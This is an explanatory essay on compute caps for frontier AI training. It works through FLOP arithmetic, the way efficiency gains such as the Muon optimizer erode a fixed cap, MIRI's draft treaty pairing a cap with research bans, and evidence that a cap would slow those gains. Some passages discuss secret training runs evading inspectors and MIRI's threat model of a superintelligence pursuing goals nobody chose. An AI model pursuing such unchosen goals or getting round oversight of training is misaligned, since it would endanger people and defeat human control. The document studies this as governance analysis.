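# Algorithmic efficiency gains and compute-based bans on frontier AI

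## What a compute cap limits and why its effect fades

A compute cap is a legal ban on training artificial intelligence (AI) models with more than a stated amount of computation. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements around such a ban, hoping to halt work on the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, until people know how to build them safely. But developers keep finding better ways to train models, which reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed cap allows more capable models each year. Supporters and critics of caps disagree about how fast this happens and whether governments could counteract it.

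### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, computers feed the model huge amounts of data (mostly text, for a chatbot), compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a frontier model, thousands of chips repeat this for weeks or months.

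All of that work is arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places, and a run's FLOP count is the total number of these operations. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a machine works. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a limit that recurs in proposals for a cap, would take about 5,300 of those chips a week, or about 100 of them a year, running constantly at full speed.

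The count can also come from the model's design. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter in use, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

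Both inputs are choices that a developer makes before the run starts.

### Why regulators count computation

A regulator worried about dangerous AI would rather limit capability directly, for instance by banning any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. But developers find out what a model can do by training it and then testing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, chose to limit FLOP for this reason. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that by the time a test reveals a dangerous model, the model already exists and may be impossible to contain.

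Companies, by contrast, can calculate compute in advance, and already do so to book chips and raise money. Compute is also somewhat related to what the regulator cares about. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to do better on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can see how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design, and that training runs using more compute cost more. They estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small firms.

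Outside checking is so far mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that no government there has set up an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect undeclared runs.

A larger difference between these rules and a cap is their purpose. The first compute threshold in force anywhere, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP but did not forbid them. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine, and they advise against basing a developer's obligations on compute alone. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the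 European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using a threshold to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models of the moment. They advise against using one to track a fixed level of capability over time, which efficiency gains make increasingly hard. A cap has to do that, because it is meant to keep the world below a level of danger that does not rise just because the frontier does.

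### The 2023 treaty draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes treaty text that sets two compute thresholds in Article II. Above the Moratorium Threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between the Danger Threshold, initially 10^21 FLOP, and the Moratorium Threshold, developers could proceed if they showed that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the ban on possession and use would cover models already in service, such as the original GPT-4, which outside estimates put at around 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the Moratorium Threshold.

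Miotti's draft treaty explicitly addresses efficiency gains. Article I defines "algorithmic improvement" to cover any advance in method that reduces the computation, data, time or cost of building advanced AI. Article III commits states to a conference in Geneva one year after the treaty takes effect, and at least yearly after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The stated reason is that dangerous systems will need less computation as methods improve. The summary at the front states more directly that the thresholds will come down over time.

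But the operative text provides only for a review. It sets no schedule or formula for lowering the limit, and no rule lowers it if the conference ends without agreement. Article VI would let an international agency adjust both thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith towards creating that agency. No article restricts the research that produces algorithmic improvements, although the draft defines them. Article II also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever their compute. But applying that ban as the cap fades would require knowing a system's capability, and the draft counts FLOP because nobody knows this in time.

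Proposals also differ on how high to set the cap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists limits of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP among the agreements it compares. The highest is from a later plan that Miotti helped to write.

### How a better method gets under the limit

A compute cap is hard to get around at any given time, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. The cap becomes less effective through efficiency gains, which are changes in algorithms, data or training methods that let a model reach the same capability with fewer FLOP.

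A recent example is a change of optimizer, the rule that turns the error measured at each training step into an adjustment of the parameters. For nearly a decade the usual choice was AdamW, which decides separately for each parameter how far to move it. A newer optimizer, Muon, adjusts whole blocks of parameters together. It evens out the adjustment so that a few directions of change do not dominate, then rescales it to about the size AdamW would have used.

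In the experiments of *Muon* (2025), models trained with the new Muon optimizer needed 48 to 52 per cent of the FLOP that AdamW needed to reach the same error level, and the advantage grew slightly with model size. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites a separate study by Liu and colleagues that also found a roughly twofold gain. Developers seem to believe these results, since Zhipu AI used Muon to train GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

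Muon has a compute-equivalent gain of about two, meaning that AdamW, the older method, would need about twice the FLOP to match it. Under a compute cap, this has the same effect as doubling the limit. A run that would take 2×10^24 FLOP with AdamW, exceeding a 10^24 limit, takes about 10^24 with Muon. The developer doesn't need to hide anything or use extra chips.

Other efficiency gains are harder to identify. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

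### One year under a fixed cap

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect when DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP, is the best model of its kind. At first, no one can legally train a model that matches it. Suppose also that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls threefold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023. Some estimates for recent years are many times higher. After one year, matching DeepSeek-V3 takes 10^24 FLOP, which the cap allows.

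In general, if a capability takes C FLOP today, the limit is L and requirements fall by a factor r each year, the capability fits under the limit after

t = log(C/L) / log(r) years.

With the unrounded 3.3×10^24, the answer is about thirteen months. After t years, a run at the limit is equivalent to one that used L × r^t FLOP with the methods available when the cap began.

| Years after the cap begins | FLOP to match DeepSeek-V3 | Worth of a 10^24 FLOP run, in starting-day methods |
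|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 10^24 | 3×10^24 |
| 2 | 3.3×10^23 | 9×10^24 |
| 3 | 1.1×10^23 | 2.7×10^25 |
| 5 | 1.2×10^22 | 2.4×10^26 |

Under Miotti's treaty, the first review conference would meet just as the limit in the second row came into force, so the delegates would already be a year behind. Shortly after the seventh year, the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3 would fall below even the Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP, and the treaty's safeguards would no longer apply to such a training run.

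The example assumes that efficiency gains continue at their earlier pace under a cap, which is disputed. It also describes matching an existing capability. Surpassing the best existing model may be harder, and the threefold rate doesn't measure that.

Still, a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP has matched an older one trained with more. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of the figure for Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier. The newer model did better on the post's benchmarks when it could reason at length before answering, and the two were about level before the later stages of training. A 10^24 cap would have banned the older model and allowed the newer one. This is only one pair,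 chosen partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so it is weak evidence about the typical rate of progress.

The Qwen comparison also shows that a training cap doesn't limit the computation used when someone runs a model. Models that reason at length use more of it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a 10^24 FLOP model that performs like a 10^27 FLOP model when given ten thousand times the usual computation during use. It adds that returns level off and that researchers need considerable time to get past each plateau.

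Post-training, the further training done after the main run, causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, and that it usually cost around one per cent as much as the main run at the time. So even on its first day, a cap on the main run limits an input but leaves some room for capability to grow.

### Three ways to respond

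A government that has adopted a cap could leave it unchanged. This makes sense if the cap is so far below the dangerous level that the halt will achieve its purpose before efficiency gains use up the margin, or if the cap slows those gains. The margin is hard to judge because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges this uncertainty in its own compute limits.

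The government could instead lower the cap as requirements fall. In the worked example, it would have to divide the limit by three every year to keep the cap equally restrictive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another proposal for a pause that rests on compute thresholds, calls for regulators with the power to revise limits quickly for this reason. Somebody would also have to measure the rate correctly, the parties would have to keep agreeing, and enforcement would have to work on smaller and smaller runs. After three years the limit would be about 3.7×10^22 FLOP, which four A100 chips could reach in a year at full speed. Heim and Koessler also point out that as the same compute gets cheaper, a threshold catches more people with fewer resources, which increases both the burden on them and the expense of oversight.

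The remaining option is to restrict the research itself, so that compute requirements stop falling and the cap can stay fixed. Officials would have to recognise the relevant research, which might be a new optimizer or a better way to clean data, and find the people doing it. They would also have to persuade the public that some knowledge about software is dangerous enough to forbid. A government could combine research restrictions with a falling cap, so that the restrictions could be looser and the cap could fall more slowly.

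MIRI wants a cap and research restrictions together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) pairs a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP with a ban on research that would advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. On another view, a cap would itself slow efficiency gains, because most of them come from methods whose advantage grows with compute, according to *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a linkpost from MIT FutureTech researchers. The most pessimistic view is that no cap could hold, because every fall in compute requirements lets more people break the limit in smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

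## MIRI's case for pairing a cap with limits on research

An early version of MIRI's plan dealt with efficiency gains only by lowering the cap. MIRI's researchers added the limits on research later.

### From a falling ceiling to a research ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described the early version in March 2023 in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *TIME*. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that train the most powerful models and to track every AI chip sold. He also wanted them to cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and to lower the cap over the years to "compensate for more efficient training algorithms". Militaries would get no exemption. He considered an exemption for systems that work only on biology and never learn from internet text, but was ready to drop it if it complicated the ban.

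Under a falling compute ceiling, researchers can publish whatever they like, and regulators lower the ceiling afterwards. Yudkowsky didn't say how fast the ceiling should fall, or how low it could go and still work.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes a treaty to limit chips. Member states would gather the computing power that could train or run more powerful AI into places that international observers can monitor. Keeping more than a few chips unmonitored would be a crime, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest setting the limit at "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024" (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work).

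They give eight chips as an example and don't calculate the number. On the book's website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they name the chip as Nvidia's H100, which is about three times as fast as the A100. They argue for a low limit because one set too high could kill everyone, while one set too low gets in the way of a few people with interesting projects, who would have to spend at least $270,000 to own nine H100s. Eight H100s at full speed perform about 2.5×10^23 FLOP a year, so reaching 10^24 would take about four years.

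The website also calls for a ban on research, which the 2023 article did not. In *Why a research ban?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need much harsher measures, and those measures would fail sooner. So they would make it illegal to publish new AI algorithms. They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might share results in secret. But they expect a ban to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and nearly all companies, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the few who remain. The percentage is a guess, and it matters because, by their own account, a single paper in 2017 started the boom in language models.

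Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 25 per cent, wrote in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten that the plan fits its authors' assumptions. He complained that they spend too much time on how to control chips and too little on how to get the major powers to agree.

### The aims of the draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, drafted a treaty based on these ideas. They want to prevent anyone from creating artificial superintelligence until people can do so safely, while keeping existing AI systems available. The draft goes further than a ban on publishing, since it would prohibit member states from carrying out the most dangerous research or helping others with it.

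Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so under the draft, officials would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

MIRI also wants the halt to begin before AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Such systems could find more efficient algorithms quickly enough to offset hardware restrictions, and once they exist, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Scher and colleagues designed their draft mainly around training and say controls on use would be more invasive.

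MIRI's main fear is human extinction. Developers don't write a model's goals by hand, and Scher and colleagues think that a much more capable model could pursue goals that nobody chose. Alexander guesses that people at MIRI put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99 per cent. But the draft argues from a figure of 10 per cent, which it describes as common among experts, and holds that even this justifies a halt. So a reader can reject MIRI's pessimism and still support the draft. The case for research limits also assumes that the halt has to last a long time.

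### Three training limits

The draft has one limit for new models, a lower one for changes to old models, and a third above which inspectors get involved.

| Limit | FLOP | Rule for runs above it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Banned |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Further training of an existing model banned |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Allowed up to the bans, with approval and monitoring |

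A developer might try to lower the count by changing the arithmetic, for example by storing each number with more or fewer digits. To prevent this, the draft uses the larger of two figures, the total number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic. It would also let an international technical body approve larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP for the main ban because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods and wanted to leave some room for methods to improve. The limit is a little below the compute used for several strong models that anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek-R1 about 4×10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. A run at the limit would cost roughly a million dollars. The limit is a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's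 AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53, although those laws impose duties on developers and don't stop them from training.

MIRI didn't think the best models of late 2025 were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the cap below them because nobody knows how far beyond them the danger begins. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. MIRI gave little weight to the argument for a higher limit that inspectors would notice a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips much more easily than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000.

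The cap has to leave room for algorithmic progress before the agreement starts as well as during the halt. MIRI guessed that an agreement might take effect one to two years after it wrote. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, a 10^24 FLOP run on the starting day would match a run of between 3×10^24 and 9×10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. That is about level with the three open models above, or a little beyond them. The cap would therefore start at the near-frontier of 2025 rather than below it, though still well short of the largest models of that year, around thirty of which had used more than 10^25 FLOP. MIRI adds that more recent data point to a much faster fall. If requirements fell tenfold a year, the same run would match one of 10^26 FLOP after two years.

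The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the parameters of many of them. Governments cannot recall those files, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop people from making large changes to them. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a company could not resume an old model's main training run.

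The limit of 10^23 FLOP is still fairly generous. Heim and Koessler put post-training at one per cent of the compute used in the main run, so a developer could give a 10^25 FLOP model another full round of it. However, the developer would need inspectors' approval and could use only known methods.

The Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, since 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it. Models trained at that scale have seemed harmless so far. For runs between this threshold and the ban, a developer would hand over the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could also test the finished models to help determine whether methods were improving despite the ban and whether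 the limits needed to change.

The approved list connects the cap to the research limits. If someone invented an optimizer like Muon, which halves the compute needed, after the agreement began, it would not be on the list, so nobody could legally use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP. If inspectors found it in such a run, that would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban. There is no such check below 10^22 FLOP. If research somehow continued at its old pace of threefold a year, then after a little over four years a run just under the Monitored Threshold would be equivalent to a 10^24 FLOP run using the methods available when the agreement began.

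MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, keeps the same three limits. By then six months of the expected wait had passed, enough for algorithms to become about 1.7 times as efficient at a threefold yearly rate. The *Summary* also states that better hardware, as well as better algorithms, makes a dangerous model easier to train. Faster chips don't change how many operations a FLOP cap allows, but they let a developer reach the cap in a smaller building for less money, which makes a secret run easier.

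### Three dangers in continued research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They give three reasons for doing it here.

Scher and colleagues want limits on research partly because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. They use Ho and colleagues' rate of threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors who wanted to keep the same assurance about what people could train would have to extend monitoring each year to clusters a third the size of the smallest they monitored the year before. If this went on long enough, people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked.

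MIRI says this would happen "eventually", and the date depends on how much compute superintelligence would take with the methods available when the halt begins, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that it would take 10^27 FLOP. If the requirement fell threefold each year, it would drop to 10^24 FLOP after a little over six years and to 10^22 after about ten and a half. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a fast home machine could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a year. In practice it would take longer, because consumer chips have less memory and struggle with large models. Still, on these assumptions, home computers would become a problem within the first decade or so of a halt that MIRI thinks could last several decades.

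Another worry is that efficiency could jump suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the usual rate. If requirements fell steadily by a factor of three each year, governments would see the agreement weakening and could respond, but a jump might give them little warning. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about a method that makes much better use of the computation spent on running or fine-tuning a model, because the draft limits main training runs most directly.

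A jump of 7.2× would not defeat the draft's limits by itself, because the ban starts at 100 times the Monitored Threshold. It would matter more late in a halt, after steady gains had used up most of that margin. It's unclear how sudden such a jump would be. Developers took several years to turn the transformer into a capable chatbot, so officials might have time to act if they recognised the importance of a new method, though few people recognised the transformer's importance in 2017.

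The last danger is that somebody finds a different way to build AI. All the limits assume deep learning, the approach behind today's models. Scher and colleagues think that other approaches would probably use far less computation, in which case a FLOP cap would not stop them. They give no estimate or example, so this is the most speculative of the three dangers. Lowering the cap would also help least here, because regulators would have no trend to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares add on the book's website that a ban on new models would not remove the risk, because people could study how existing language models work inside and use what they learn to invent more efficient algorithms.

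A ban aimed only at today's methods could even make this worse, because researchers who wanted to keep working might move to approaches the treaty doesn't mention. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues define AI broadly, though they admit that their definition may be too broad, since it could cover a spellchecker. They would first restrict certain kinds of machine learning research, then extend the restrictions if another approach began to look capable of producing superintelligence.

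### Whether one limit works without the other

Scher and colleagues argue for pairing a compute cap with limits on research because AI gets more capable both when developers use more computation and when they have better algorithms. If governments limit only one of these, capability can still rise through the other.

The argument is easier to check as a formula. Let C be the FLOP used in a training run and A the efficiency of the methods, with A = 1 on the day that the agreement begins. The run is then worth

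E = C × A

in starting-day methods, and a larger E generally means a more capable model. If the law holds C below a limit L but researchers keep raising A, the best legal run is worth L × A, which keeps growing. If the law freezes A but leaves C alone, developers can buy more chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the compute behind frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year.

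Pilz, Heim and Brown, who are outside MIRI, support the first half of this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They find that as training gets more efficient, more people can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can get better performance out of the same resources. Under a cap, this means that inspectors have to watch more people and that the best legal model gets better.

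Capability can rise through whichever factor the law leaves unrestricted, but that doesn't mean governments need both a compute cap and limits on research.

C and A may not be independent. Researchers test new methods by running experiments, and some methods help only in large runs. If a cap slowed the growth of A enough, a separate research ban would add little. MIRI's argument depends on algorithms continuing to improve at something like their old pace.

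The case for research limits is much stronger for the long halt that MIRI wants than for a short one. If superintelligence takes an illustrative 10^27 FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would hold for a little over six years without any limits on research. That would be enough for a five-year halt. Over thirty years, threefold annual gains multiply to about 2×10^14, so a fixed cap would have to start at around 5×10^12 FLOP, which one H100 performs in five thousandths of a second.

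Governments could also lower L as A rises, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. This keeps E constant, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a research ban. MIRI prefers one because a cap that falls threefold a year would eventually reach equipment that ordinary people own, and it doesn't think governments could or should police that. Someone who believed that inspectors could enforce very low limits, or that a halt would end before the cap got that low, could accept the rest of the argument and not restrict research. The draft keeps a falling cap as an option, since officials could change its thresholds after it takes effect.

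The formula also leaves out the computation used when a model runs and the gains from connecting a model to other software. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques such as prompting that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Some gains would therefore remain possible even if both limits worked perfectly. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem, and describe the growing use of computation at run time as an early sign that the link between large training runs and capability may be weakening.

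### What the authors concede

MIRI calls its choice of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute, using the methods and data available before the agreement. The Monitored Threshold is a second bet, that illegal research discoveries would not make 10^22 FLOP enough. One reader replied that superintelligence might be possible with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 27 hours. The reader thought that enforcing a limit that low would be very impractical, and that MIRI should build a plan that doesn't depend on it. There is no evidence for 10^20 in particular, but nobody can rule it out by measurement, and it is a hundredth of the level at which the draft's monitoring begins.

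MIRI points out that scaling laws predict a model's errors but not what it will be able to do. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are now improving quickly. MIRI thinks forecasters might be able to make solid predictions if research limits held for a while. This is a separate argument for limiting research, since better predictions would help officials decide where to put the cap.

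The length of the halt matters most for the pairing, and Scher and colleagues are cautious about it. They want the agreement to last until the dangers have passed, but write that this "may not be practical". In their announcement of the draft, they expect that the halt could last decades. The conditions they suggest for ending it include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They would also want a single, globally monitored project to carry out any eventual development.

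Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and a treaty built for decades can always end early. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be good enough at it, or may not be trustworthy, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. They consider relying on such a plan an irresponsible gamble. Their own plan is also a gamble, though they would argue that it errs towards caution.

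The draft could fail sooner for reasons that have little to do with algorithms. Countries outside the agreement might build superintelligence, or a member might do it in secret. A member could also withdraw with twelve months' notice, although the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective the longer governments wait. They acknowledge the political will doesn't exist yet. In its *Summary*, MIRI instead sketches a gradual path that starts with the United States and China promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

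Scher and colleagues also think the halt might eventually undermine itself. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to weigh the risk of letting it succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence first. Every efficiency gain makes that suspicion more reasonable, because a secret project would need fewer chips.

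## The view that a cap would itself slow efficiency gains

MIRI wants limits on research because it expects training methods to keep improving after a cap takes effect. Some researchers doubt that the methods would improve nearly as fast under a cap, because they think much of the past progress came from the growth of training runs. If so, a cap that stopped this growth would also slow the progress, and it might remain effective for many years without any ban on research.

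On this view, a cap would slow efficiency gains in two ways. Some of the best existing methods give a large advantage only in large runs, which a cap would restrict. Researchers also need computation for the experiments they run to find new methods.

### Why a method can help more in a larger run

Muon gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 2x, which changes little with the size of the run. If every improvement worked like this, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would benefit from each new method as much as a developer free to use 10^27.

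Some improvements work differently. A model's error, measured above a floor that no amount of training removes, usually falls as a power of the training compute C. Suppose the error is a × C^−p with an old method and b × C^−q with a new one. A new-method run of C FLOP then matches an old-method run of D FLOP when

a × D^−p = b × C^−q,

which gives a compute-equivalent gain of

D / C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1).

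If q equals p, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same for runs of every size. If q is larger than p, errors fall faster with the new method as runs grow, so the gain rises with C and the improvement is scale-dependent. With q/p = 1.4, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.5.

An improvement whose benefit grows with compute can look like steady progress long after it was invented. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the example of a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that most language models used before the transformer, but doesn't improve at all relative to a plain transformer. The method stays the same throughout, so the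 yearly gain over the LSTM comes entirely from the bigger runs, and a cap would end it at once.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this view. Economists usually model AI capability as algorithm quality multiplied by training compute, so better algorithms always help. In the extreme version, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Under a permanent cap, algorithms would eventually reach the limit of what the allowed compute can use, and further research on them would not raise capability.

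### The transformer's growing advantage

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced that gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

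Most components mattered little. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44×, a newer activation function gave 1.17×, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05×. A few changes, such as the choice of optimizer, came close to 2×. The gains also overlapped. Based on the separate results, the researchers expected that restoring four older components together would require 3.43 times the compute, but it required only 1.33 times as much. They compare testing parts singly to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T.

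They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer run of about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one of about 3×10^16. Based on those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. The gap between the modern transformer and one with 2017-style components stayed roughly constant.

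Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement that depended on scale. Developers have to divide their compute between a larger model and more training data. The influential Kaplan rule of 2020 put too much compute into larger models, and the Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected this by growing the model and the data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, but did not test, an efficiency gain from this correction of 3.7× for a run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP and nearly 10× for one of 2×10^23. They took these sizes from a trend line for notable models, which is well below the largest training runs of 2023 and 2025.

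| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3× | Measured |
| 3×10^16 | 26× | Measured |
| 1.3×10^22 | 6,930× | Extrapolated |
| 2×10^23 | 21,400× | Extrapolated |

The extrapolated figures also include a published estimate for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Of the 21,400× gain, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10×. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that these two changes make up 91 per cent of the total, measured in orders of magnitude because the gains multiply. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.5.

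The authors conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They also think that small developers have gained much less from new algorithms than large developers have. If so, a small secret run is less of a threat than a threefold yearly fall in compute requirements would suggest.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, so the estimate for 10^23 extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost no time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale, but another study found little difference between transformers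 and a design that mixed in LSTM parts. In a later version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cut the total gain at 2023 compute to 3,360×, with a range of 485× to 35,860× in one sensitivity test, and dropped the 21,400× figure.

### Progress with compute held fixed

The rate that matters for a cap is how fast methods improve when training runs don't grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes this rate from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. In those results, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it did, but only 155× if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Yearly growth falls from 3.5× to 1.9×, and the doubling time lengthens from about seven months to about thirteen.

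Gundlach and colleagues mention a gain of only about 20× at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26× they measured in smaller runs. Extending the line between their two measurements gives roughly 110×, so Forethought's figure seems better.

Forethought applies this to MIRI's draft agreement, which justifies its research ban partly by the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If much of that fall came from growing training runs, there is less reason to expect the same fall under a cap. A hard cap would then work better than MIRI assumed, and governments would have less need to ban and monitor research. In the earlier illustration, where superintelligence takes 10^27 FLOP with the methods available at the start, a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP lasted a little over six years with efficiency improving threefold a year. With efficiency improving 1.9× a year,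 it would last about eleven.

Even 1.9× may be too fast, because nearly all of the 155× comes from a single event, the arrival of the transformer. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a more direct measurement of progress after that. Researchers combined publicly known model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public training data, trained small models on these combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With data and design improving together, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the cap in the illustration would last about fifteen years.

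These results are encouraging for supporters of a cap, but they come from runs at least 100,000 times smaller than MIRI's limit. Even the extrapolated gains in Gundlach and colleagues' paper are for runs of at most 2×10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. So if governments had imposed a 10^24 FLOP cap in 2012, developers could have made all of those gains without breaking it. The cap would only have kept the total gain over the LSTM from exceeding its value at 10^24 FLOP, which is above 21,400× on the same extrapolation.

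The case for a cap therefore depends on future gains. Developers have already trained many models with 10^24 FLOP or more, so they have had most of what today's methods can give at that size. Under a fixed cap, further gains would have to come from new inventions. But if someone invented a method as important as the transformer, developers under the cap would get its full advantage at 10^24 FLOP as soon as they learned to use it. The argument that a cap would slow efficiency gains therefore does little to answer MIRI's worry about sudden jumps, even if the steady trend between jumps turns out to be slow.

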